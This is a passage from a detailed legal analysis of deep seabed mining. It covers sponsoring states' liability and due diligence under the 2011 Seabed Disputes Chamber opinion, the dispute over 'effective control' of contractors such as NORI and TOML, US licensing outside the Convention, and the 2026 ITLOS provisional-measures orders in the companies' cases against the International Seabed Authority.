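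The fund still does not exist, because the Council has not adopted the rules that would create it. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) lists liability and environmental compensation among the issues the Council left unresolved in March 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in July many members again described liability as a key outstanding issue. One regional group wanted to limit liability to harm caused by breaches of the regulations or standards. One delegate thought several kinds of liability might be needed to avoid gaps. Two delegations proposed and offered to lead a working group on the subject.

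The delay has probably done little harm so far, because nobody has mined commercially and exploration is less risky. It would matter much more once mining began. A fund that relied on contractors' payments would also hold the least money in the first years of mining, when operators had the least experience. The Council could require contributions before production starts, but that would make the first mines more expensive.

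### Why a contract with the company is not enough

Nauru had attached a summary of its draft sponsorship agreement, which set demanding terms, to the 2010 proposal. The company would need the state's approval before it explored or mined. It would have to report every six months during exploration and every quarter during mining, give inspectors free access to its ships, carry insurance, provide a bank guarantee and reimburse Nauru for any claims against the state. Nauru could suspend the work after a serious breach and end its sponsorship if the company did not remedy the breach.

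The Chamber nevertheless held in paragraphs 223 to 226 that no sponsor can meet its obligations by contract alone. Annex III of the Convention requires "laws and regulations" and "administrative measures". A contract also gives outsiders no rights they could use against the state. It may be secret too, since the Authority requires a certificate of sponsorship but not the agreement behind it. Other countries then could not check whether the sponsor had met its obligations. A state can still use a contract to add to its laws.

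The Convention requires sponsors to act in the interest of all states, but Nauru's agreement with the company mainly protected Nauru, by making the company pay if someone sued the state. The interest of all states can hardly depend on a private agreement that the two parties could decide to relax.

The Chamber left the details of national law to each government, but it gave some guidance on what the measures should achieve:

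- They must make the contractor's obligations enforceable, and may include active supervision and coordination with the Authority (paragraphs 218 and 239).
- They must be in force for as long as the contract is, and must also cover obligations that continue after exploration ends (219 and 221).
- Governments should keep them under review so that they meet current standards (222).
- They must be "reasonably appropriate", and the state must choose them in good faith and with regard to the benefit of mankind as a whole (228 to 230).
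- They may deal with the company's finances and technical ability, the conditions for a sponsorship certificate, and penalties (234).
- On the environment, they must be at least as strict as the Authority's rules and may be stricter (240).

These measures control the contractor and also serve as the state's defence if the contractor causes damage. A government therefore has a selfish reason to regulate well, provided it believes someone might bring a claim.

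### National sponsorship laws

In 2011 the Chamber mentioned only two national laws, those of Germany and the Czech Republic. Many other sponsors have legislated since. Belgium and Fiji did so in 2013, Tonga in 2014, Singapore and Nauru in 2015, and China in 2016. The United Kingdom updated its 1981 mining law in 2014. The Pacific Community, a regional development organisation, ran a project funded by the European Union that helped island states draft their laws. The opinion was probably not the only reason for these laws, because the number of contractors was also growing fast. But it made legislation a condition of protection from liability, and Nauru and Tonga, whose applications had prompted the request, were among the countries that legislated.

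Under paragraph 219, a state needs a law to be diligent and to escape liability, but not to obtain a contract for its company. Nauru's case shows why this is a weakness. The Council approved both companies' applications in July 2011, less than six months after the opinion, but Nauru did not pass its law until four years later. If its contractor had caused serious damage in the meantime, Nauru would have had trouble claiming the exemption from liability. The Authority could have prevented this gap by asking to see a law before it signed the contract.

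The Authority's secretariat collects information about these laws, and the Council took note of its latest report on 20 July 2026. Information about whether governments enforce them is harder to find. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Council urged the sponsors concerned at the same session to provide information about their contractors' non-compliance and their own responses to it. The request suggests that the Council had not been receiving this information reliably, although sponsors have a direct obligation to assist the Authority.

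### Legal weight and later influence

The 2011 opinion is advisory, so neither the Council nor any sponsoring state has a legal duty to follow it. Ignoring it would still be risky, because the same Chamber decides disputes about the Area, and a sponsor's failure to act reasonably could come before it (paragraph 230 of the opinion). A judgment in such a case would be binding, and the judges would very likely start from what the Chamber held in 2011. The Authority's Assembly welcomed the Chamber's decision to answer the request (International Seabed Authority, 2011).

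Legal scholars received the opinion well. French (2011), in *From the Depths*, argued that it mattered for international environmental law and general international law as well as for the seabed. *Obligations and Liability of Sponsoring States Concerning Activities in the Area* (2013) describes the opinion's clarification of sponsors' obligations as significant. This praise seems justified because, although the Chamber borrowed much of its account of due diligence from *Pulp Mills*, it applied the concept outside any country's territory and tied it to precaution.

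The most serious criticism is that the loss from an accident can fall on its victims, or on the marine environment, even when everyone agrees that the contractor was at fault. The burden of proof adds to the problem, because a claimant has to show what a proper inspection would have found several kilometres underwater, and the sponsor and the contractor are likely to hold most of the evidence. The Chamber's reading of the Convention is still convincing, because Annex III plainly exempts a state that has taken appropriate measures, and residual liability would have removed that exemption.

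It is also fair to complain that the opinion is vague. "Reasonably appropriate" measures could mean either a detailed licensing system with its own inspectors or a short law and an annual report. The Chamber declined to be more specific because it thought policy choices belonged to governments. That was proper for a court, but it left sponsors without the checklist Nauru had asked for.

The opinion soon influenced law beyond mining. In March 2013 the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission, an organisation of West African states, asked the full Tribunal, among other questions, what duties countries have when their ships fish illegally in other countries' waters. ITLOS (2015) applied the Chamber's account of due diligence to these flag states. They must make proper efforts to stop their vessels from fishing illegally, but are not liable for every violation. The Tribunal acknowledged that a flag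 state's relationship with a ship differs from a sponsor's with a contractor, but considered that the duty to "ensure" means the same thing in both cases.

The Tribunal used the concept again in its May 2024 opinion on climate change, holding that states must act with stringent due diligence to prevent marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The International Court of Justice also applied a stringent due diligence standard to climate harm in July 2025. A government has far more control over a single mining company it chose to sponsor than over a whole economy's emissions, so the standard may be easier to apply to seabed mining than to climate change.

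The opinion also continues to shape the mining rules. The Council has been trying to define "effective control", the test that helps determine which states must sponsor a company. In July 2026 the Netherlands and Canada, which lead those talks, cited the 2011 opinion, along with the Convention and the 1994 Agreement, as the legal basis for their draft.

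## Who controls a sponsored contractor

A mining company can register in one country, answer to that country's regulator, and take its money and instructions from another. The Convention requires sponsorship from any member state that has "effective control" of the company, or whose nationals do, but it does not define the term. In *Effective control*, a discussion paper for the Authority, the former British government lawyer Whomersley (2023) found that the phrase first appeared in a 1975 negotiating text. The drafters left no record of what they meant by it.

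"Control" now has two main readings. Under regulatory control, the controlling state is the one whose law governs the company, normally the state where it registered. Under economic control, it is the home state of whoever ultimately owns, finances and manages the company.

In practice, the Authority has followed the regulatory reading. According to Zhou and Lin's *Study on the interpretation and application of the concept of "effective control"* (2024), its secretariat concluded in 2014 that a company's nationality and its sponsor's commitment should be enough to establish effective control. *Effective control and state sponsorship in deep seabed mining* (*Marine Pollution Bulletin*, 2024) also found that the Authority had accepted registration alone.

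### What the treaty supports

The best precedent for the regulatory reading is the 2014 case of the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian ship with Spanish owners. Article 94 of the Convention requires a state to effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over ships that fly its flag. Guinea-Bissau argued that Panama was a flag of convenience and had no hold over the owners. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea looked at Panama's paperwork and safety inspections, saw no reason to doubt its control, and did not consider where the owners were. Whomersley expects judges to read similar words in the same treaty consistently.

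Zhou and Lin reply that Article 94 covers a state's duties towards ships it has already registered, whereas the sponsorship rules decide which states must vouch for a company. The wording of Annex III is a stronger objection. The Annex requires a second sponsor if "another State Party or its nationals" effectively control the applicant. Private citizens can own or manage a company, but they cannot regulate it, so control here must include something other than regulation. The International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control* (2025), a handout for the Council's talks, diagrams a case in which a contractor has the nationality of state A, a national of state B controls it, and both states sponsor it.

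The meaning of "effective control" matters even more for reserved areas. Elsewhere, a company can be eligible through its nationality, without any test of control. To apply for a reserved area, a company must be sponsored by a developing state and also effectively controlled by that state or another developing state. If being subject to the sponsor's law counted as effective control, the control requirement would add almost nothing to the sponsorship requirement.

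Currie (2023) argues in *Submission on Effective Control*, a paper for the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, that every private contractor must be under the effective control of its sponsor or the sponsor's nationals. That overstates the requirement for ordinary sites, but it is close to the rule for reserved ones.

The regulatory reading is much easier to apply, because checking a certificate of registration takes minutes, while tracing control through a multinational group could take months. Whomersley notes that a parent company may be a passive investor in its subsidiaries or may run them all as a single business.

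### NORI and TOML

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML) show why the choice matters. NORI was registered in Nauru and TOML in Tonga, but when they applied for reserved areas in 2008, both were subsidiaries of Nautilus Minerals, the Canadian company that later approached the Enterprise. According to Zhou and Lin, the financial and technical records in the companies' applications showed that they relied on parent companies in developed countries. Some Council members, including Germany and the Netherlands, questioned whether companies like these should qualify, but the Council approved both applications in 2011.

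The two companies received sites that others had already surveyed. International Seabed Authority (2024) records that NORI's 74,830 square kilometres came from areas contributed by German and Russian contractors and by the Interoceanmetal joint organisation. TOML's 74,713 came from German, Japanese, South Korean and French contributions.

Both companies have since changed owners. NORI passed to another Canadian company, DeepGreen, which also acquired TOML in 2020, after Nautilus collapsed. DeepGreen renamed itself The Metals Company in 2021. The sales did not transfer the contracts, which NORI and TOML still held.

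A contractor needs the International Seabed Authority's consent to transfer its contract to another company. The Authority has no formally adopted procedure for such transfers, according to its *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026). The draft mining rules have a separate provision on changes of control.

The Metals Company has described the sponsorship terms in its annual reports. Each subsidiary pays its sponsor a yearly administration fee and will owe a further payment based on the nodules it recovers. The further payment gives the sponsors, Nauru and Tonga, a financial interest in mining starting early.

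The table applies the two readings to NORI. TOML's case is the same, with Tonga in place of Nauru.

| | Regulatory control | Economic control |
|---|---|---|
| Which state has control? | Nauru, where NORI is registered | Canada, through the parent company |
| Which states must sponsor NORI? | Nauru | Nauru and Canada |
| Can NORI apply for a reserved area? | Yes | No, because no developing state controls it |
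| Which states could be liable for their own failures? | Nauru | Nauru and Canada |

A second sponsor would help the victims of an accident, since Canada could pay a claim that would ruin Nauru. But Canada has supported a moratorium on mining in the Area since 2023, so it would probably refuse to sponsor NORI. The company could therefore lose its eligibility under the economic reading.

It is also harder to apply than the table suggests. The Metals Company's shares trade in New York, and its investors come from several countries. The Authority would have to decide whether the controlling state was the one where the parent is registered, where its managers work, or where its largest shareholders live.

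### Impossible Metals Bahrain

The same questions apply to the most recent application for reserved areas. The International Seabed Authority's *Application for approval of a plan of work for exploration* (2025) describes Impossible Metals Bahrain as a company registered and headquartered in Manama, under Bahrain's jurisdiction. The company applied in September 2025 for 74,761 square kilometres in six blocks, from areas that German, Russian, Japanese, French, South Korean and British contractors had contributed. The published summary does not name the company's owners.

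Impossible Metals itself is American, and the United States cannot act as a second sponsor because it is not a party to the Convention. If the American company controls the applicant, the economic reading would only bar the applicant from reserved areas, without adding another responsible government.

The Enterprise did not object to the application, but the Legal and Technical Commission has not yet recommended it. The Commission sent the company questions and received an updated application on 28 May 2026. Less than a month later, the company reported material changes involving a share transfer agreement, its fundraising and its operating partner. It said it would need some months to resolve them, and the Commission postponed the matter to its next session, in 2027. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, at the Council's July meeting, the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition suggested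 rejecting the application.

The share transfer would not change who controls the company under a purely regulatory test, as long as the company stayed registered in Bahrain, but the transfer could determine the outcome of the application under an economic test.

### The case against sponsorship by registration

Critics argue that the Authority's practice lets companies choose their regulator. Zhou and Lin say developing countries attract companies because they offer looser rules, cheaper sponsorship and priority in reserved areas. The Chamber warned against sponsors of convenience in 2011, but it could not give every sponsor the same inspectors or money.

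A sponsor may also have little power over the people who make a contractor's decisions. Nauru can penalise NORI, but NORI's parent company is in Canada. In July 2026 one government asked the Council to address cases where a foreign parent overrules the instructions of the state where the contractor is registered.

The other main complaint is that foreign companies are using areas meant for developing countries. Zhou and Lin put The Metals Company's share of the allocated reserved areas at 52.5 per cent, but they include Marawa, a Kiribati-owned contractor that worked closely with the company, and appear to leave out a Jamaican contract signed in 2021. By the International Seabed Authority's figures, contractors from developing states hold 502,411 square kilometres of reserved seabed. NORI and TOML have about 30 per cent of this, and Blue Minerals Jamaica, which Zhou and Lin link to a Swiss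 group with the same board of directors, has another 15 per cent. Even on these lower figures, foreign groups back the contractors that hold nearly half of the total.

The profits may also go abroad. The International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control Background note* (2023) reports that contractors may be paying tax through a parent company in a developed country instead of in the developing country that sponsors them. The parent's country would then receive the revenue while the sponsoring state carried the liability. The note also warns that a parent with several contractors could gain a monopoly, because no sponsoring state would regulate the parent itself.

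### What small states gain

Supporters of the present practice can point to the difficulties that arise without a foreign partner. Marawa belongs to Kiribati, so it comes closest to what the critics want. In July 2026 it was still searching for a strategic partner, and the Commission was still monitoring it over concerns about its performance. India contributed 150,000 square kilometres of reserved area in the Indian Ocean, and by 2024 nobody had taken up any of it. If the Authority excluded every company with a foreign parent, more reserved seabed would probably go unused.

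A sponsor with a partner receives fees now and may receive much more later, without risking its own money on exploration. Reuters' *Bahrain sponsors deep-sea mining firm Impossible Metals for international permit* (2025) describes Bahrain's sponsorship as part of an effort to diversify its economy.

Training is a weaker argument for sponsoring a company. Contractors' programmes selected 35 trainees from 339 candidates between March and July 2026, but contractors from rich countries must also provide training, and citizens can apply even if their country does not sponsor a company.

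Sponsorship has given Nauru more influence. Any member can speak in the Assembly, but Nauru could invoke the two-year rule in 2021 only because it had a company that intended to mine. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the country, renamed the Republic of Naoero in July 2026, wants to protect its role as a sponsor and keep the rules workable for small island states. These aims also suit The Metals Company, so it is hard to tell how far Nauru is speaking for itself.

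Supporters can also argue that the Convention allows the practice. According to Zhou and Lin, the secretariat acknowledged in 2016 that developing countries' contractors had close ties to foreign companies, but found no breach of the Convention. The Commission wanted to look further into what this meant for the common heritage. In a statement published by Impossible Metals, the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, presented Bahrain's arrival as a sign of the system's "universality, legitimacy and functionality" but left the technical assessment to the Commission.

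The practical arguments are fairly strong, but the legal argument is weaker for reserved areas, where the treaty requires control as well as sponsorship. Zhou and Lin hope that an economic test would push foreign companies to transfer money or real control to developing countries to qualify. Some might do so for a well-surveyed site, but others would probably leave, putting the sponsor in Kiribati's position.

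### State-run contractors

The two readings rarely conflict when a government does the exploring itself. India's contractor is its Ministry of Earth Sciences, which has an exploration area of 75,000 square kilometres in the central Indian Ocean. India needs no sponsor, and if the ministry breaks the rules, the breach is India's own, so the government cannot defend itself by showing that it supervised a private company properly.

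China works through separate bodies that it sponsors, including the China Ocean Mineral Resources Research and Development Association (COMRA) and China Minmetals, a state-owned mining group. Their regulator and ultimate owner are both in China, so China is the sponsor whether control means regulation or ownership.

China Minmetals also holds 72,745 square kilometres of reserved seabed, nearly as much as NORI. Some of it came from an area that COMRA, another Chinese body, had contributed for developing countries. China counts as a developing state under the regime, and an economic test would not change that. Such a test could exclude NORI, the subsidiary of a fairly small Canadian company, but not China Minmetals, one of the world's largest metals groups.

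Nauru may be unable to make NORI obey. A government that runs its own contractor may not want to enforce the rules, since doing so would expose its own failures and delay its own project. But India and China have far more money than Nauru or Tonga to pay for damage, and their contractors are unlikely to look for a more lenient sponsor.

### Negotiating a definition

The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the intersessional working group on Effective Control* (2025) sets out two proposals for defining effective control in the mining rules. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom defined it as the power to ensure that a contractor's affairs follow the wishes of another state or its nationals. Canada emphasized meaningful economic ties. Some delegations worried about shell companies, and others about new barriers for developing countries.

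Both proposals would probably cover a wholly owned subsidiary such as NORI, but they could differ in less obvious cases. Suppose citizens of the sponsoring state own 60 per cent of a contractor, and a foreign bank lends it most of its money. The bank has strong economic ties to the contractor but no power over its decisions. If the loan agreement also let the bank choose the directors, the bank would probably have control under either definition.

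In July 2026 the Netherlands and Canada proposed a "factual approach" to deciding who controls a contractor, in place of an economic or regulatory one. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates supported the idea but disagreed about how to apply it. One regional group wanted the Commission to examine ownership, voting rights, finance and the people behind key decisions, and to keep checking them throughout the contract. Another delegation wanted respect for each state's right to decide how its companies are run. One member wanted to avoid extra costs for developing countries, and a few members noted that the Commission would need experts in company law.

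The Netherlands wants a standard in place before the Council considers any application to mine. Exploration continues under the existing practice, and on 20 July 2026 the Council extended NORI's contract by five years, even though the company was suing the Authority over an inquiry into its conduct.

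## Mining licences from outside the treaty, and the contractors' lawsuits

The Authority opened that inquiry after NORI's parent, The Metals Company, which also owns TOML, turned to the United States for permission to mine. The United States never joined the Convention and has its own law for licensing companies to mine the international seabed. Another subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, has applied for American licences in the same part of the Pacific as NORI and TOML.

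### The American law of 1980

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as an interim measure while governments were negotiating the Convention. One of the Act's stated purposes was to encourage a treaty that would give "legal definition" to the common heritage of mankind, according to *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, a blog article from UiT The Arctic University of Norway.

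Under the Act, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for oceans and weather, can grant a ten-year licence to explore or a 20-year permit for mining, or "commercial recovery". Only American citizens and companies can apply, so a Canadian group needs an American subsidiary. NOAA first checks that the application is complete, then certifies that the applicant has the money, the technical ability and an acceptable plan. It then proposes terms, assesses the environmental impact and holds a public hearing before it decides. Four consortia obtained exploration licences in 1984, but nobody has received a permit to mine.

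A licence keeps out other American companies, and companies from countries that have agreed to respect American licences. It gives no rights against anyone else, because the Act disclaims any American sovereignty or ownership over the seabed.

ASIL Insights (2025), a briefing from the American Society of International Law, treats the recent American policy as a return to the national licensing of the 1980s. But the United States now has no partners. The seven states that signed the 1984 Provisional Understanding with it have all joined the Convention.

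### The 2025 order and the applications

President Trump signed Executive Order 14285 on 24 April 2025. S&P Global (2025) reported that the order directed federal agencies to start granting licences for deep-sea minerals in US waters and beyond any country's jurisdiction. According to ASIL Insights, the paragraphs about the international seabed appear to have been added after The Metals Company lobbied for them.

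Five days later, the company's American subsidiary applied to NOAA for a mining permit and two exploration licences. The permit would cover 25,160 square kilometres and the licences 199,895, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Deep sea mining uncovered part three* (2025). NORI's and TOML's contracts with the Authority together cover about 149,500. The company did not publish the exact boundaries at first, but it said the sites included resources it had already measured, so DLA Piper suspected an overlap with NORI's area. *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, by the legal scholar Antsygina, describes the overlap with both NORI's and TOML's areas as substantial.

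NOAA later changed its regulations so that a company can apply for a licence and a permit together. Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026), a briefing for investors, describes the order and the new rule as a regulatory framework parallel to the Convention, and warns that the competing frameworks create uncertainty. The Metals Company USA then submitted a combined application for a site it calls TMC USA-A. According to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026), NOAA published a notice of the application in August 2026.

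NOAA also certified what appears to be a separate exploration application from the company. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release from one of them, says that NOAA released none of the relevant documents for public review, including studies of the environmental effects and evidence that the company qualified for a licence. The suit relies on the procedures in the 1980 Act. If it succeeds, it could delay a licence, but it would not settle whether the United States may license mining in the Area.

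On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on its application for a licence and a permit. Its shares rose 13 per cent that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by early December.

Other companies have followed. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), a reprint of a Mongabay analysis, reports that the sites companies hold or want under American law in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much area as the Authority has designated for mining activities there. Companies submitted most of the American applications within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing contracts for 25 years.

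Some of the American sites overlap with each other, and some with the Authority's contract areas. The American sites also cover about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, equal to nearly a tenth of the nodule area that the Enterprise could offer a partner in 2024. An American permit there would let a company mine seabed that the Authority is keeping for the Enterprise and developing states, without offering either a share.

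The United States has also begun to lease seabed in its own waters. On 19 November 2026 it auctioned two leases off American Samoa, covering about 127,500 square kilometres, according to *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026), an article by the European environmental group Seas At Risk. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reported that a private company bid $6 million. Days before the auction, a federal court had found that a government agency had not properly assessed the risk to protected species. The dispute over these leases is about American environmental law, and the Authority has no say in it.

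### Can a country outside the Convention license mining in the Area?

The United States takes part in the Authority's meetings as an observer but cannot vote or obtain a contract from the Authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. Antsygina's *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* reports that in June 2025 the United States told a meeting of the Convention's parties that Part XI does not bind it.

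The United States argues that a country outside Part XI remains under the older law of the high seas. Congress declared in the 1980 Act that seabed mining was one of the freedoms of the high seas. A country using that freedom must show reasonable regard for other users but needs nobody's consent. The legal scholars Kraska and Rewatkar, whom Antsygina cites, add that the Act avoids appropriating the seabed because it claims no sovereignty, ownership or exclusive rights. On this view, a mining company can own the minerals it extracts without owning the seabed, just as a fishing company owns its catch without owning the sea.

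The opposing argument is that common heritage has become customary law and so binds even states outside the Convention. A rule becomes customary law only if states follow it widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it. The Authority has 172 members, many of which have written its role into their national laws. Thirty-nine of them, together with the African Group, have reaffirmed that the Authority is the only body with jurisdiction over the Area. Some delegations go further and argue that common heritage may be a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state can exempt itself.

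Few dispute the narrowest version of the principle, that no state may appropriate the seabed. The United States claims no part of the seabed and voted for the General Assembly's 1970 resolution on common heritage. The disagreement is over a broader rule that nobody may take minerals without the Authority's consent. Some scholars believe the ban on appropriation already includes this rule. But Rüdiger Wolfrum, a former president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, has written that common heritage as customary law contains no moratorium on national mining.

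The evidence for the broader rule is weaker than the number of treaty members suggests. Members that leave the minerals alone are doing what the treaty requires, so their conduct shows little about what they would be obliged to do without it. Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially either, so states have had no mine to protest against or tolerate.

Even if the broader rule is customary, a state that objected to it consistently while it was forming is exempt. The United States has a fairly good claim to exemption from the Authority's powers, which it has resisted since 1982, although its signature of the 1994 Agreement complicates its record of objection. Its claim is much weaker for the principle of common heritage itself. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

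The American position also has a practical weakness for miners, because if seabed mining is a freedom, their rivals have it too. By American reasoning, another country's ship could collect nodules at a site where NOAA had given The Metals Company USA a permit, and the company could object only if the ship interfered with its work. Contracts with the Authority offer stronger protection because they oblige all members to respect the contractor's exclusive rights. This may be one reason The Metals Company wants to keep NORI's contract while it seeks an American permit for some of the same seabed.

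Members of the Authority could make American licences less valuable without challenging the United States directly. Article 137 forbids them to recognise rights over minerals recovered outside Part XI. In 2026 the Authority's Secretary-General proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber how far this duty goes, and whether the ban on appropriation is customary law. If a ship landed nodules mined under an American licence in a member state, for instance, that state might have to stop local refiners from buying them. Antsygina believes that a strong duty could make mining under the 1980 Act commercially unviable. But governments would have to pass laws against their own refiners, insurers and traders. Antsygina also considers it far from certain that the Assembly would ask for an opinion.

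Canada might also have duties. Article 139 of the Convention requires members to ensure that their nationals, and companies that they or their nationals control, comply with Part XI, and it does not expressly limit this duty to sponsoring states. On a broad reading, Canada would have to make reasonable efforts to restrain The Metals Company's American subsidiary, although it sponsors neither that company nor NORI. Antsygina doubts that the drafters intended this. Part XI gives only sponsors a legal means to control contractors, and most legal systems treat a foreign subsidiary as separate from its parent.

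### The Authority's inquiry

The Authority has no power over the United States or over a company that holds only an American licence, but it does have contracts with NORI and TOML. On 21 July 2025 its Council asked the Secretary-General to get more information from contractors at risk of breaking their obligations, and told the Legal and Technical Commission to report on the results. The Commission was to pay particular attention to the duty to act in accordance with the "multilateral legal framework" of the Convention and the 1994 Agreement.

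The Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026. According to the Chamber's order in NORI's case, ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), they all replied that nothing had happened that might put them at risk. NORI added that the Council's decision was unlawful and that the Secretary-General had no power to supervise contractors in this way.

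The Commission then told the Council that two contractors required "specific attention for possible non-compliance". They were NORI and TOML. In a letter of 16 March, the Secretary-General asked NORI to answer three questions by 31 May:

1. Had it done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might contribute to the appropriation of part of the Area or its resources outside the Convention?
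2. Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights in its contract area?
3. Had it shared data from its exploration with anyone outside the contract, or would it?

TOML received the same questions, according to the ITLOS order in its case. Three days after the letter to NORI, the Council supported the inquiry but asked the Commission to ensure "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage". The companies later relied on this instruction in court.

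Neither company answered the questions. In April they asked the Commission what procedure it was following and what the questions were based on. The Commission's chair replied in May that she could not take a position until the members met, which would be after the deadline. The companies declared a dispute five days later.

### Cases 34 and 35

NORI and TOML filed their cases against the Authority in early June 2026, the first disputes between opposing parties to come before the Chamber. The companies argued that the Authority had singled them out without a hearing and had not explained the facts or the law behind its questions. They did not ask the judges to decide whether they had broken their contracts.

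The Authority replied that the complaint was premature because it had found no breach and taken no decision, and had only asked for information in a private letter. It had also offered to extend the deadline to 5 July and to hold consultations on 29 and 30 June. NORI rejected the consultations, which would have taken place just before the court hearing on 2 and 3 July.

Nauru supported NORI in court, although the Authority objected to Nauru taking part at that stage. A sponsor has to help the Authority secure compliance, so siding with the company under investigation was awkward. But Nauru's vice-president argued only for a fair procedure, which a government can reasonably want for a company it sponsors.

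The companies wanted provisional measures, which are temporary orders that protect a party's rights until the final judgment. To grant them, the Chamber had to find that it probably had jurisdiction, that the rights in question were plausible, and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. On 18 July it unanimously found that NORI and TOML met these conditions, but it gave them much less than they asked for. The table lists the requests in NORI's case.

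| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| NORI: suspend the inquiry and take no further steps in it | Refused; the inquiry may continue |
| NORI: prevent the Commission from issuing or using any findings | Refused |
| NORI: prohibit any step against its contract extension that the inquiry has influenced | Granted only in weaker form; the Authority must follow its rules and due process |
| NORI: stop the Authority from aggravating the dispute | Granted, but the order binds NORI too |
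| NORI: any other measures needed to protect its rights | The Authority must explain its procedure and questions, and give NORI a reasonable time to answer |
| Authority: reject all of NORI's requests | Refused |
| Authority: make the companies pay its costs | Refused; each side pays its own |

The Authority had argued that any loss to NORI would be lost revenue, which money could compensate for. The Chamber disagreed because a company that misses its chance to respond while officials are still forming their views cannot easily get that chance back. It welcomed the Authority's promises of fair treatment but thought them too general. Both sides had to report on their compliance by 31 August.

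### Due process and discretion under Article 189

Article 189 of the Convention keeps the Chamber from reviewing the Authority's discretion or striking down its rules. The judges can still decide whether the Authority has applied a rule to a particular company in a way that conflicts with its obligations, and whether it has exceeded or misused its powers.

The Authority argued that decisions about whether to question a contractor, and what to ask, were discretionary by nature. It said the drafters had not wanted judges to micromanage it, least of all during an investigation. NORI accepted that the Authority could choose whom to question, but argued that it had to treat any company it questioned fairly.

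The Chamber agreed with NORI on this point. It held in paragraph 132 that observing due process is "extraneous" to the exercise of discretion, because the legal framework requires it. The judges can therefore examine whether NORI understood the questions and had time to answer them, but they cannot decide whether its answers reveal a breach or whether it deserves a longer contract.

The judges drew largely on the Authority's own documents to decide what due process requires. They cited the Council's instruction of March 2026, a Commission paper on how to identify underperforming contractors fairly, and a report in which an earlier Secretary-General warned of an "inherent conflict of interest" when the same body approves contracts and enforces them.

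Rozas Porras (2026), in *Can a Private Company Litigate the Common Heritage of Mankind?*, questions whether procedure can be kept separate from discretion, because the more a fair procedure requires, the less freedom the regulator has. If due process only means that the Authority must explain its questions, the inquiry can continue almost unchanged. If it also means that the Authority must disclose all its evidence before asking anything, a contractor could tailor its answers to what investigators already know. The Chamber did not decide how much due process requires. Its finding on jurisdiction is also provisional, so the judges could still change it when they decide the merits.

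### NORI's extension and TOML's deadline

NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026, four days after the order. The company had applied in January for a five-year extension. At the end of June, at NORI's request, the Chamber's president told both sides to do nothing that might undermine a later order. The Authority interpreted this broadly and advised the Commission to stop considering the extension as well, so NORI's contract could lapse because of its own request for protection. The Commission resumed work in July, after NORI made clear that it still wanted the extension.

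The Council approved the extension on 20 July, so NORI's contract now runs until July 2031. Antsygina thinks the Chamber indirectly helped NORI by requiring the Authority to keep the extension separate from the inquiry. The inquiry had not found a breach, so the Council had no finding to hold against NORI. The Authority can still suspend or end the contract, but only for serious, persistent and wilful violations.

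TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027, about two months before the Council is due to meet again. The Authority's procedures may keep the contract in force until then. In court, NORI quoted a provision under which a contract continues until the Council can consider the Commission's recommendation. NORI argued that the Authority has no discretion to treat such a contract as expired, but the Chamber did not rule on the point. If the inquiry produces findings before the Council considers TOML's extension, the Authority will find it harder to keep the inquiry separate from the extension than it did with NORI.

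### Who gained from the orders

The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) quotes chief executive Gerard Barron as saying that the Chamber had confirmed the legal rights of the company's subsidiaries. The Chamber found only that those rights were plausible, though the International Seabed Authority never denied that contractors are entitled to due process. The Authority said in its statement only that it had taken careful note of the orders and that the inquiry remained in effect.

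Antsygina points out that every contractor, not just these two, now has a proven way to challenge the Authority's procedures in court, even before it takes a final decision. Rozas Porras fears that repeated lawsuits could turn the Authority from a body that manages the seabed for everyone into something like a business partner that owes contractors a comfortable relationship. He is somewhat reassured that the Chamber held the Authority to its own promises and did not borrow from the law that protects foreign investors.

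Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, emphasises that the Authority kept its power to investigate, which seems the best description of the legal outcome. The judges refused every request that would have stopped the inquiry, and the Authority can comply with the order mainly by explaining itself and allowing more time. The judges also noted in paragraph 63 that a contractor has no independent title to the minerals and that its rights are inseparable from the regime. That passage could weaken NORI and TOML's case when the Chamber considers the merits.

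Louisa Casson of Greenpeace has called the lawsuits a "distraction tactic" to draw attention away from the company's American plans. Antsygina replies that a unanimous ruling is hard to reconcile with a purely tactical suit, but accepts that the cases also serve the company's strategy. Her reply shows that the complaint had merit, but not much about the motive. The timing suited the company. The Council had expected the Commission's report in July, and NORI received its extension that month before there were any findings. But the lawsuits may not have caused the delay, since the Authority itself told the judges that the end of the inquiry was "a long way off".

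### One group inside and outside the regime

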